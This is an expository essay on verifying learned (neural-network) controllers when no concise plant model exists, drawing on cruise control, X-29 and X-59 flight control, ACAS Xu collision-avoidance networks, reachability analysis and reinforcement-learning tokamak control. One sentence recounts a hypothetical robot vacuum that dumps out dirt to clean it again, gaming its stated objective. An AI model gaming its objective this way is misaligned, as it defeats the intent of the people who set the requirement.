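# Verifying learned controllers when there is no concise model of the controlled process

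## How control software is normally checked against a model of the plant

Control software reads sensors and sends commands to motors, valves or wing flaps to make a physical process behave as its designers want. Engineers call that process, including the actuators, the plant; it may be an aircraft, a car or a furnace. Before running the software on the real plant, they usually write a plant model, a mathematical description of how the plant responds to commands and disturbances, and use it to check whether the software is safe. This practice is called model-based design. Learned controllers, which get their behaviour from training on data or from trial and error, are hard to check this way when nobody has a plant model short enough to analyse.

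### A car that holds its speed

Cruise control is the usual teaching example. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) describes a system that is meant to keep a car at constant velocity as the slope of the road changes, by measuring the speed and adjusting the throttle. The car is the plant. Its state is the present information needed to predict its behavior, given future commands. Here the state is a single number, the speed. The input is the driving force that the throttle produces. The hill is a disturbance, an effect on the plant that the controller did not command. The controller is the rule that turns measured speed into throttle. Because the throttle affects the speed and the controller uses the speed to set the throttle, the plant and controller form a closed loop, which engineers call feedback.

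The plant model is x' = f(x, u), where x is the state, u the input and x' the rate at which the state changes. The controller is u = h(x). Substituting the controller into the plant model gives x' = f(x, h(x)), which describes the closed loop. A requirement such as "the car never exceeds the set speed by more than 1 m/s" is a statement about the solutions of that equation.

For the car, f comes from a balance of forces, which is also where python-control's *Cruise control design example (as a nonlinear I/O system)* starts: mass times acceleration equals the driving force minus gravity, friction and air drag. Take a car of 1,000 kg whose drag is 50 newtons for every metre per second of speed, and a set speed of 30 m/s. Holding that speed on the flat takes 1,500 newtons. Let the controller apply those 1,500 newtons plus another 450 for every metre per second by which the car is too slow. If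 e is the speed error, the closed loop on a flat road is

1000 e' = −(50 + 450) e, or e' = −e/2.

The error decays with a time constant of 2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds if the throttle stayed fixed. A 3% slope pulls the car back with a force of about 294 newtons, which slows it by 0.6 m/s with feedback and by nearly 6 m/s without it.

Suppose the requirement is that the speed settles within 1 m/s of the set value on slopes of up to 3%. Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and the arithmetic above does this for the model. Validation is checking that the requirements and the models fit the real need and the real world. Here that includes checking whether the car still weighs 1,000 kg with four people in it and whether the roads are really no steeper than 3%, since at 8% the same controller loses almost 1.6 m/s and fails. *Verification & Validation (V&V)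 of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms differently. It uses "validation" for testing performance against the requirements, and puts most desktop simulation under verification and most hardware and flight testing under validation.

### Modelling, design and proof

Engineers first build a model of the plant. They can derive it from physics, as with the car, or use system identification, which means exciting the real plant, recording its response and fitting equations to the data. They can also combine the two methods. At this step, they check the model's predictions against measurements. Walker and Tischler (2021), in *Identification and Control Design of a Sub-Scale Flybarless Helicopter*, used system identification on a small helicopter. They converted flight data into the frequency domain and identified a model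 that captured the strong coupling between rotor and fuselage, then designed a controller for it, tested the software and flew it.

The next step is to design h. The designer uses the model to predict the closed-loop behaviour for each candidate controller, and can reject a bad one in seconds and at no risk.

A compact model of this kind is most useful in the next step, analysis. The main question is whether the plant is stable, meaning that it returns to the desired state after a disturbance. Each simulation checks this for only one starting state and one disturbance, but a Lyapunov function can establish it for all of them at once. A Lyapunov function V(x) is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory of the closed loop. A familiar example is the energy of a pendulum with friction. The energy can only decrease, so the pendulum must end up hanging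 still, and we can conclude this without solving for its motion. Formally, the gradient of V multiplied by f(x, h(x)) must be negative at every state other than the desired one.

For the car, V = e² works. Its rate of change is 2e·e' = −e², which is negative unless the error is already zero. With a hill of up to 3% added back, V still falls whenever the speed error exceeds 0.6 m/s, so the error shrinks to within that band and stays there. This one-line argument covers every starting speed, as long as the drag law holds and the engine can deliver the force. It uses f explicitly, including the car's mass and drag.

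### Room for the model to be wrong

No plant model is exact, so the classical approach requires a margin for error. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) defines the gain and phase margins. Feedback works by opposing errors, but a sine wave travelling round the loop, through the controller and plant and back, lags more as its frequency rises. At some frequency it returns half a cycle late and reinforces the error instead. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the loop could change at that frequency before the closed loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop could tolerate at the frequency where the wave returns at its original strength. Flight control typically requires a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two) and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

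These margins can be converted into the modelling errors that a controller can tolerate. Grauer lists them for the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was highly unstable without its computers. At Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, the model has a phase margin of 35 degrees at 14.3 radians per second, so the loop could tolerate about 43 milliseconds of delay missing from the model. Its gain margins are −6.8 and +5.0 decibels, so the control surfaces could be a little less than half as effective as modelled, or nearly 1.8 times as effective, before control was lost. There are limits in both directions because an unstable aircraft can be lost through too little correction as well as too much. A known limitation of these margins is that each varies either gain or phase while holding the other fixed, so modest errors in both together can destabilise a loop that looks comfortable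 on either margin.

A plant model can also reveal that a requirement is close to unattainable before anyone has designed a controller. Write S for the ratio of tracking error to command at each frequency ω. Under mild conditions a theorem of Hendrik Bode's fixes its total:

∫ ln|S| dω = π × (the sum of the growth rates of the plant's unstable motions).

The right-hand side depends only on the plant, so no controller can alter it. A controller that suppresses errors at low frequencies therefore amplifies them at higher ones, and a more unstable plant forces more amplification. The control theorist Gunter Stein applied this to the X-29, which had an unstable growth rate of 6 radians per second and hardware usable up to 40 radians per second. His formula gives a peak amplification of about 1.7, but guaranteeing a phase margin of 45 degrees requires 1.3 or less. Stein said that if the design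 teams had done this calculation at the start, they would have agreed that "this thing is going to be marginal" instead of arguing for years. Even a calculation this simple needs correct facts about the plant, and Grauer confirmed the general insight but not the source of the 40. Stein had taken the first structural vibrations as the limit, but NASA's own documents put them at about 70 radians per second.

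### Running the code

Up to this point the controller has been a set of equations. What flies or drives is compiled software on a particular computer, and engineers get there by replacing one simulated part at a time with the real one. Konatala and colleagues describe the sequence clearly for a Cessna Citation II. (Their controller was an experimental learning one, but the test benches are the conventional ones.)

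Testing began with the controller as a block diagram connected to a detailed simulation of the aircraft, which engineers call model-in-the-loop testing. The simulation is the plant model, which receives the controller's commands and computes the aircraft's motion. Engineers can also use it to create test conditions by setting the altitude, the airspeed or an error in the centre of gravity. For software-in-the-loop testing, C code generated from the block diagram replaced the diagram, while the simulated aircraft was kept. The results of the earlier run serve as the expected output, so any difference points to a problem in the translation into code.

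For hardware-in-the-loop testing, the team turned the aircraft model into code that ran in real time and connected it to the controller through the same middleware that would later run on board. This stage generally connects the real control computer to a simulated plant, and it can expose late signals, overloaded processors and crossed connections. Then, on the ground, they replaced the model with the aircraft itself to confirm that sensor data arrived and that the servos followed dummy commands. In flight, they used the model only for prediction, comparing the flight records with the simulated ones.

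Engineers rely more on simulation when they cannot test the controller in the plant's real operating environment. In *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, Grip, Lam and colleagues tested the helicopter in a vacuum chamber with thin air, where a tether offset the extra pull of Earth's gravity and the helicopter could move only half a metre sideways. They tested navigation outdoors on a different drone. Only the simulator could combine the various aspects of the Martian environment in one flight. They therefore computed margins for a family of models covering hover, forward flight and updraughts. They perturbed the parameters at random, by 20 to 30% (three standard deviations) for those they had measured in experiments and by 100% for small ones that came only from theory.

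### The X-59

The X-59's control system is a good example of the sequence because the aircraft is hard to control. NASA and Lockheed Martin built it to fly supersonically with a quiet thump instead of a boom, and the shape that makes it quiet causes the difficulty. According to *X-59* (Brandon, 2024), the chief engineer's account from shortly before the flight tests, the aircraft is unstable in pitch over much of its flight range, and a deviation doubles in about 0.22 seconds if the controls are held still. The long fuselage also bends at around 5 cycles per second, close enough to the control frequencies to interfere.

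The aerodynamic model came from computed airflow and wind-tunnel tests, and the designers made the controller's gains depend on dynamic pressure, Mach number and weight. At the preliminary design review, the loops mostly met the standard margins of 6 decibels in gain and 45 degrees in phase. Those margins were partly the result of an oversimplified model, and they shrank with each refinement as the team updated the aerodynamics and added better models of the structure, sensors, actuators and delays.

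Redesigning the aircraft would have defeated its purpose, so the team reconsidered what the margin was meant to cover. Under the standards, it covers modelling error and errors from wear and maintenance. Grauer notes that the usual levels are meant to last the whole life of a military aircraft. The team proposed 4.5 decibels and 34 degrees for a single research aeroplane. To support the lower margin, they ran the model repeatedly with random errors in aerodynamics, sensors, weight and delays, and required a probability of instability below 5 in 100,000. Estimating such a small probability well takes about 200,000 ordinary random draws by Brandon's rule of thumb, so they sampled more heavily from the extremes, where failures were most likely, and corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling.

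In this exercise, the probability of instability did not correlate with the gain and phase margins, which is a problem for anyone who uses a margin to measure risk. The accuracy of the probability also depends on the assumed errors. Some of these came from experience rather than measurement, including errors of up to 50% either way for effects such as the bending of the structure.

Before the first flight, the team connected the real aircraft, with its engine off, to a ground computer. According to NASA, the computer fed the aircraft simulated altitude, speed and temperature while a pilot in the cockpit operated the controls and the control surfaces moved. Engineers then injected failures to see whether the system compensated and the pilot could recover. They found things to adjust, especially in the software.

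The aircraft first flew on October 28, 2025, according to NASA's *integrated aviation systems program gallery*. Brandon describes a plan to keep testing the model in flight. Small programmed movements of the control surfaces would let engineers estimate the actual stability margins in real time, with 3 decibels and 22.5 degrees as the limits for continuing, and update the aerodynamic model as they went. After the 25th flight, on August 21, 2026, NASA (2026) reported that flying qualities, stability margin and structural loads all closely matched the simulations, though this is the agency's own progress report and gives no figures for how close the match was. The project also had two problems that an aerodynamic model would probably not have predicted. The progress report mentions that the team had to stop the aircraft from treating nuisance alerts as cautions, and the second flight had ended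 early because of an indicator light that NASA (2026) later attributed to a false positive.

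## Why a safety claim about a controller needs a plant model

From the first stability margins to the simulated flight on the ground, the X-59 team checked its software against a model of the aircraft. The argument that learned controllers may have to do without such checks runs as follows:

1. Safety is a property of the closed loop. A controller is safe or unsafe only in combination with the plant it commands.
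2. To prove a closed loop safe, one has to cover every state it can reach, including states that nobody has tried.
3. Covering them all takes a description of the plant that a person or a tool can analyse.
4. So where no such description exists, there is nothing to prove the safety claim against.

These statements apply equally to learned and hand-written controllers. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) connects them to learning. Engineers verify ordinary software against what the paper calls a "fixed and known machine model". A proof that a sorting program works, for instance, assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual specifies. The designers of a robot, however, know its surroundings only in part. That lack of knowledge is also a reason to use learning, so the plants for which engineers most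 want a learned controller may be the ones they can least describe.

### One network, two plants

A very small example is enough to show why the plant matters. Let the state be a single number x, an error that the controller should remove, and let u be the command. At each time step

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t).

Here a sets what happens to the error if nobody intervenes, and b sets how strongly the plant responds to a command. The controller is a neural network with two neurons. Each neuron computes a ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is

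u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

Only one of the two terms is ever non-zero, and in both cases u = −0.5x exactly. Substituting this into the plant equation gives the closed loop:

x(t+1) = (a − 0.5b) x(t).

Take a = 1, so that the error stays constant without control. If b = 1, the error halves at each step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. If b = 5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so it goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and keeps growing in magnitude as the controller overshoots further each time.

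The network is identical in both cases. Its output is always half the size of its input, a small change in x produces a small change in u, and the command always opposes the error. We can prove all of this for every possible x, and u = −0.5x describes the network completely, so there is nothing more to learn about it. Yet with b = 5 the error grows without limit, even though the command still opposes it at every step, which may sound like enough for safety.

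With a = 1, the loop is stable exactly when b lies between 0 and 4. A controller designed for b = 1 therefore tolerates a plant up to four times as responsive, a gain margin of 12 decibels. A plant with b = 5 exceeds that margin. To prove stability, it is enough to show that b lies between 0 and 4. Measurements of the plant might establish this, but no analysis of the network can.

The weights of a trained network are some evidence about the plant. Training on a plant with b = 5 would not have produced this network, because trial and error would penalise a gain of 0.5 and probably settle near 0.2, which removes the error in one step. But this evidence depends on the training having worked, and it only concerns the plant as it was during training (or the simulator that stood in for it). If a mechanic later fits an actuator five times as strong, the weights will not reflect the change in b.

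ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is a similar case. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that fit into 3 megabytes. The networks became a standard test case for verification tools. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced one such tool and used it to prove that none of the 42 networks it checked for this property ever advises "clear of conflict" in a defined region where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

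Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, connected the networks to a plant model and tried to prove that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. The model made the networks' task easier by assuming that sensors were perfect, that the aircraft turned instantly and exactly as advised, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Working backwards from the collision states, their search usually took less than a minute to find a starting state that led to a collision, and the collisions recurred when they replayed the encounters with the original networks. In one encounter the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into the path. The networks were an early prototype and the plant was idealised, but some real intruders do fly straight, so a real system would have to handle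 these encounters too.

### Covering every reachable state

The reachable set of a closed loop contains all the states it can enter from given starting states. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) bases a safety proof on an estimate of this set. The estimate must include every state the loop can enter during the period in question.

In the one-variable example, suppose that the error starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and must never exceed 2 in size. With b = 1, the interval shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and keeps shrinking, so the requirement holds. With b = 5, it grows to ±1.5 and then to ±2.25, which breaks the requirement at the second step. Both calculations apply the plant equation to the entire interval at once, without simulating a trajectory, so we could do them only because we had the equation.

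Testing many individual states is a weaker substitute, because unsafe states can be rare. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters on the same idealised model. They found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch for encounters in which the aircraft were also converging vertically. That is about seven collisions per hundred batches, so at least nine batches in ten must have found none, even though collisions were possible.

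van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA report, describe what happens to this kind of reasoning when there is no plant model at all. Their example is an automatic gearbox whose controller learns by trial and error when to shift. One requirement is that the controller never shifts down in first gear. Once learning has stopped, an engineer can check this by looking at which action the controller takes in each state. Another requirement is that the controller never drives the engine above 6,000 rpm. Whether a shift does so depends on the car, and without a model of the car any action could lead to any state. Every sequence of states is then possible, and nobody can rule out the dangerous ones.

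The report suggests that the learner could build a model of its environment during training, for use in verification. The requirement then becomes probabilistic, for example that the chance of exceeding 6,000 rpm is at most 1 in 100,000. This approach also depends heavily on the training environment being representative of the one where the car is later driven.

All this assumes that the controller no longer changes. If it keeps learning in service, an update can invalidate any proof about the earlier version, and van Wesel and Goodloe conclude that verification then has to happen during operation.

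### What makes a model concise

A plant model can exist and still be useless for a proof. *Machine Learning in a Dynamic World* (Kokar, Antsaklis and colleagues) records a 1988 panel discussion in which the control theorist Panos Antsaklis said that a model must be "simple enough" to analyse with the available mathematics and "accurate enough" to describe the important aspects of the relevant behaviour. He warned that complex models can seriously inhibit the design of control algorithms, and thought that simpler models often suffice because feedback corrects for some of what they leave out.

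A large simulator may be accurate enough, but it is usually too complex to reason about, and running it many times doesn't solve this problem. If an engineer tries ten values of each state variable, five variables require 100,000 runs and fifty require 10^50. The runs also cover only the chosen points. To extend the result to the states in between, the engineer must know how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate, which requires reasoning about the simulator's equations.

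The ACAS Xu analysis was feasible because its plant model was small. Eight linear equations described both aircraft between commands. Bak and Tran divided the collision states into about 1.27 million pieces and could trace each piece back one second in time with a single matrix operation.

A short model can also be written in the wrong form. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) point out that industry mostly models such systems in Simulink, a graphical simulation environment, without a mathematical definition of what each diagram means (a formal semantics). They wrote a simple formal model of a self-driving car. People had already proved its safety by hand, after some simplification, but Roohi and colleagues knew of no automatic tool that could handle its dynamics. A model counts as concise if it is explicit and its equations are of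 a kind someone can reason about exhaustively, which depends partly on the tools available at the time.

Even a concise model doesn't guarantee an answer. When the plant is nonlinear, whether a closed loop stays out of its unsafe states is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin et al., 2020) stresses that this is true for any controller. Engineers therefore compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach. If this larger set avoids the unsafe states, the loop is safe. If it doesn't, the loop may be unsafe or the estimate may be too loose.

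An engineer who has only a large simulator can simplify it, but then has to show that the simple version still resembles the plant. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) describes the usual process, in which engineers verify a simple model, refine it into a complex one, generate code and then adjust the finished product by hand. Conformance is the relation that must hold between each step and the next for the verification to apply to the finished product. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) measures it by how far the outputs of two systems differ in value and in timing, and examines whether properties proved for one closed loop still hold when a more complex plant replaces the simple one. They may not, because in a feedback loop a small mismatch changes the next command, which changes the next state.

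One solution is a model that predicts a set of possible behaviours instead of a single trajectory. If the set contains everything the real plant does, a safety proof for the model also holds for the plant. In the example, if we replace b = 1 with any b between 0.8 and 1.2, the error shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6 of its size at each step, and the proof covers every plant in that range. A wider range, such as 0.5 to 5, is more likely to include the real plant, but the proof then fails because some of those loops are unstable. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sizes such sets from measurements, so the guarantee that they contain the real behaviour is statistical.

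### Refining requirements down to the network

Aviation engineers usually verify an aircraft one component at a time. They start with a requirement on the whole system, such as a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, and refine it into requirements for each component. They can then check each component against its own specification, which for software means following the DO-178C standard.

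Clavière and colleagues argue that this procedure fails for neural networks. Usually nobody has a complete specification of what the network should do, only a set of training examples, which fixes the desired output at those points and leaves it open everywhere else. Even with a complete specification, training would not guarantee that the network meets it. They therefore skip component-level verification and try to verify the whole loop, which requires a plant model.

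I think their first point is about specifications that come only from training data, because a plant model can supply a better one. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) demonstrates this for a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. It starts with a deliberately loose rule for the controller, which always allows full braking but allows other accelerations only when the gap and the relative speed satisfy certain formulas. It then uses the equations of motion to prove that any controller obeying the rule avoids a collision. The proof yields a condition on the network alone, which lists the permitted accelerations for each gap and speed. A tool checks whether the network ever violates this condition. If it never does, the model car is safe for a trip of any length.

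The same procedure works for the one-variable plant. The requirement here is that an error starting between −1 and 1 stays in that interval forever. With a = 1 and b = 1, the plant equation requires the command at x = 1 to be between −2 and 0. The network outputs −0.5, which is within this range, and it also passes at every other x in the interval. With b = 5, the permitted range at x = 1 is only −0.4 to 0, so the same network fails. We need to know b to calculate the ranges, even though checking them involves only the network.

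This is the best argument I can see against the claim that safety proofs must analyse the closed loop. Even so, someone needs a plant model before the proof, to decide what the network has to satisfy.

### What checks on the network alone establish

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) distinguishes open-loop verification, which proves properties of a network's inputs and outputs, from closed-loop verification, which proves properties of the network and plant together. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018) notes that tools built for the open-loop problem cannot verify closed-loop properties because they do not capture nonlinear plant dynamics.

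Open-loop checks can still cover a continuous range of inputs without gaps, which testing cannot do. *Reluplex* checked ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. One property was that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (a low score marks the preferred advice). The tool proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, after more than four days of computing, and timed out on the other four. It also found an input that violated a property about encounters with a large vertical separation. Such an input is useful to a developer whether or not the violation leads to a collision.

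An open-loop proof is enough for requirements that concern only the command, such as a rule against shifting down in first gear or a cap on how far the controller may deflect a control surface. Some networks also have no control loop to consider. Van Wesel and Goodloe mention a proposal by Goodrich and Barron Associates to replace lookup tables in aircraft fuel measurement with a neural network. A fuel reading is right or wrong for given sensor inputs, so one can verify the network without knowing how the aircraft flies.

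For a controller, the difficulty is choosing which properties to verify. One of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks with a reported result, but the team later decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The property about an intruder directly ahead held wherever the team tested it, but Bak and Tran still found collisions. Checking these properties therefore didn't reliably show whether the controller was safe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) attributes the problem to human designers picking the properties without considering the closed loop, and uses a model of the dynamics to work out which outputs are safe.

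### Opacity is a separate obstacle

Learned controllers are hard to verify partly because neural networks are, as people often say, black boxes. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the statistical methods behind neural networks, whose decisions are hard to understand, with formal verification, which relies on symbols with precisely specified meanings. Checking an input-output property of a ReLU network is also NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

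But this is a different problem from the missing model, and solving one doesn't solve the other. We can read the two-neuron network completely, but we still can't tell whether it is safe until we know b. If researchers learned to read large networks just as easily, they would still need a plant model to tell whether those networks were safe.

The ACAS Xu analysis shows the reverse case, in which the method needs equations for the plant but treats the controller as a black box. Bak and Tran analyzed a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before consulting a network, so they only had to run the networks on the grid points. This works for a network of any size or architecture. When they restricted the controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof doesn't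 extend to the original networks without rounding. More computing power can therefore make up for some of what is unknown about a network's internals, at least when the network has few inputs, but it can't supply missing facts about the plant.

Some requirements are also a problem because nobody knows how to state them precisely. van Wesel and Goodloe give the example "the agent should not behave erratically", and warn that a more specific version might not rule out all the behaviour it was meant to exclude. A precise requirement can also be the wrong one. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. Even with a perfect model of the robot and the room, verification would only confirm that the robot meets this requirement.

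### Does a missing model block a proof or make it conditional?

According to Russell and colleagues, a verification theorem has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A plant model is part of φ. On this view every safety proof is conditional, including the one for cruise control, which assumed a mass and a drag law.

This makes "blocks" too strong for most real plants. It would be right if we knew nothing about the plant, because then any state could follow any other. But *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (2015) observes that people know the dynamics of most physical systems in part. An engineer who has never modelled a particular furnace knows that more fuel makes it hotter, and probably knows the burner's maximum output. In the one-variable example with a = 1, knowing that a positive command raises x establishes that b is positive.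 We must also know that b is below 4, and a rough upper limit would be enough for that. Data can also supply some of the missing knowledge, either through a model fitted to it or directly, although *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) identifies extending guarantees beyond the recorded data as a central challenge for the direct route.

"Makes conditional" is therefore more accurate, but it can make the situation sound better than it is. Even if all proofs are conditional, engineers can state the condition precisely and check it for a well-understood aircraft, but not for a plant that nobody can describe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a safety proof covers the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate, so engineers have to validate the model as well as verify the controller against it.

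The gearbox example has both sorts of condition. One assumption is that nobody uses the gearbox on slopes steeper than 20%, which an accelerometer on the car can check. Another is that "the engine and gearbox are working as expected". Van Wesel and Goodloe say that such assumptions are generally hard to verify because the relevant properties are hard to measure. A plant model would define "as expected" as a specific engine speed for each road speed and gear, and a mechanic could check the real car against it. Without a model, it is unclear what would show the assumption to be false, short of a breakdown.

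## Where learned controllers are used, and whether a model was missing

Engineers could write a model of the car in the gearbox example if they needed one. It therefore matters how often people who build learned controllers lack a model, and how often they have one but choose learning for another reason.

### Motives for learned control

An early claim that the model is missing comes from *Machine-learned rule-based control*, a chapter in *Knowledge-based systems for industrial control* (McGhee, Grimble and Mowforth, 1990). According to the chapter, traditional control theory is deductive because engineers construct a model and derive the controller from it, whereas machine learning acquires control knowledge inductively, without requiring them to construct a model. The chapter recommends machine learning for very complex or poorly understood plants, which may be impossible to model.

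Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, reviewed industrial applications with a different aim. He was interested in highly skilled tasks that people perform without thinking. A good operator may be unable to explain how she runs a machine, so a learning program has to work out the rules. These cases lack a description of the operator's skill, but the plant itself may be well understood.

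Werbos (1999), in *Neurocontrol*, gave a reason for using learning that assumes a model exists. Engineers usually design a controller from models before the plant is built. When the prototype doesn't behave as intended, they spend a long time testing, remodelling and tweaking. Werbos reported that many experts put this stage at 80% of development costs for aircraft and manufacturing robots, though he cited no study for the figure. He hoped learning could automate much of this work. He saw learning as an addition to the model, and thought the best controller would combine prior knowledge, such as a physical model, with recorded data and live data from the plant.

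Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025) repeat the older claim that neural networks can "bypass the need for explicit physical models" in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review of neural controllers for particle accelerators and industrial plant. They add that networks can approximate optimal control where traditional methods struggle. CERN's projects include steering a beamline, regulating cooling towers and aligning crystal collimators for the Large Hadron Collider. In such projects a network may choose the commands, estimate a parameter from sensor signals, or predict how the plant will change, in which case the network is itself a plant model, although not a concise one.

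Fink and colleagues also mention that engineers can train a network entirely on existing or simulated data. Simulated data come from a model, so a controller that contains no model may still have been trained using one. The stated motives are therefore weak evidence about whether a model was available, and the individual cases matter more.

If modelling is the difficulty, it could be for any of four reasons. There may be no usable model, or only a simulator too large to analyse. A good model may exist but be too slow to use while the plant is running. Or the plant may be well understood, but the controller's inputs, such as camera images, are hard to model.

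### No usable model

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes the best-known early example, a controller that learned to balance a pole hinged to a cart, in simulation, by pushing the cart left or right. The controller received no equations and no examples of good pushes. It learned only from a signal sent when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track.

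In one version of the set-up, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto (1985, *Training and Tracking in Robotics*) divided the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn into ranges, which gave 162 regions. The controller had to learn which way to push the cart in each region, using a fixed force of 10 newtons. A bad push may cause a fall only much later, so one part of the controller learned to recognise regions that tended to precede failure, and the other part used this to choose pushes. The controller typically failed about 70 times before it kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes of simulated time.

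The researchers had a model of this plant and withheld it from the learner. Selfridge and colleagues took the equations for their simulation from a textbook. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal (1987), in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, called the task extremely difficult "if there is no a priori knowledge of the system dynamics", and then assumed that there was none. Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1989) observed that, given an accurate model, such tasks can be solved by dynamic programming, which computes the best decisions by working backwards from their consequences. Withholding the equations was reasonable for studying how learning works, but an engineer who wanted to verify the result could still use them.

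Selfridge and colleagues also changed the plant after training, and their experiments show that what the controller had learned was closely tied to the particular plant. They imitated a tilted track by making the push 12 newtons in one direction and 8 in the other, and a controller trained for one tilt did not work well on the opposite one. When they made the pole ten times as heavy, performance dropped, and the controller needed another 20 failures on average to recover, compared with 86 when starting from scratch with the heavy pole.

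Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, later trained the 1983 controller on a physical pole in real time. As far as they knew, this was the first time anyone had done so with a reinforcement learning controller, which learns by trial and error from rewards or penalties. It learned without a simulator, so this case does fit the description of a controller trained without a model. The controller improved with practice, but they had to set some of its parameters carefully by hand. They concluded that this limited the method to small problems, which other methods would probably control better.

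Fusion research has a more convincing case. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a tearing instability, the magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break, which can lead to a disruption that ends the experiment. Even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER, the large tokamak under construction. Higher plasma pressure is better for producing energy, but too much causes tearing, and the limit shifts as the plasma changes.

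Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to stay below this limit on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Physicists can calculate whether a plasma is stable against tearing, but the simulations are too large for real-time use, and researchers were still investigating what sets off the instability. The team therefore trained the controller on a predictive model that they had developed earlier. It takes signals from the machine's sensors and actuators and estimates the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller adjusted the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. Its reward was

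R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where β is the predicted pressure, T the predicted likelihood of tearing, and k a threshold that the team chose. Below the threshold, more pressure earns more reward. Above it, the reward turns negative, so the controller learns to put avoiding instability first.

Under a conventional controller, a comparison plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and disrupted at 3.1. The learned controllers with k = 0.5 and k = 0.7 kept their plasmas going until the planned end of the high-current phase. With k = 0.2, the most cautious setting, a large instability disrupted the plasma at 5.5 seconds. The predictive model gave a warning 300 milliseconds before the disruption and the controller commanded lower beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that operators had set for another reason. The team had not included this minimum in the training.

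Each threshold was tested in only one discharge, which is little evidence of how often any of the controllers would succeed. The team also reports that the k = 0.5 controller kept the likelihood of tearing below its threshold, but they calculated that likelihood with the same model they used for training, so the plasma's survival is stronger evidence. A proof made against the training model would have assumed that the controller could always reduce the power further. The failure showed that this assumption was false, and finding that out required no new plasma physics.

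### A simulator but no concise model

Tokamak operators must also hold the plasma in place and shape it by driving currents through coils. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to do this on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network sets the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

The team trained the network entirely in a simulator, which at each step numerically solves equations for the currents in the coils and the surrounding metal, for the total plasma current, and for the balance between magnetic force and pressure in the plasma. They then ran the trained network on the real machine without further adjustment, after a conventional controller had formed the plasma and handed over control. In the first test, the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 centimetres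 in shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The network also stabilised a tall, thin plasma whose vertical drift grew at a rate of more than 1,400 per second, which leaves time for only about seven commands before a drift nearly triples. In another experiment, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

The team knew the simulator was wrong in some regions, so they stopped a training run whenever the simulated plasma entered one, which taught the network to avoid them. They also varied the plasma's pressure, resistivity and current profile during training, over ranges taken from experiments. Both measures help with the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the real plant, but the first only works for errors that someone has already found.

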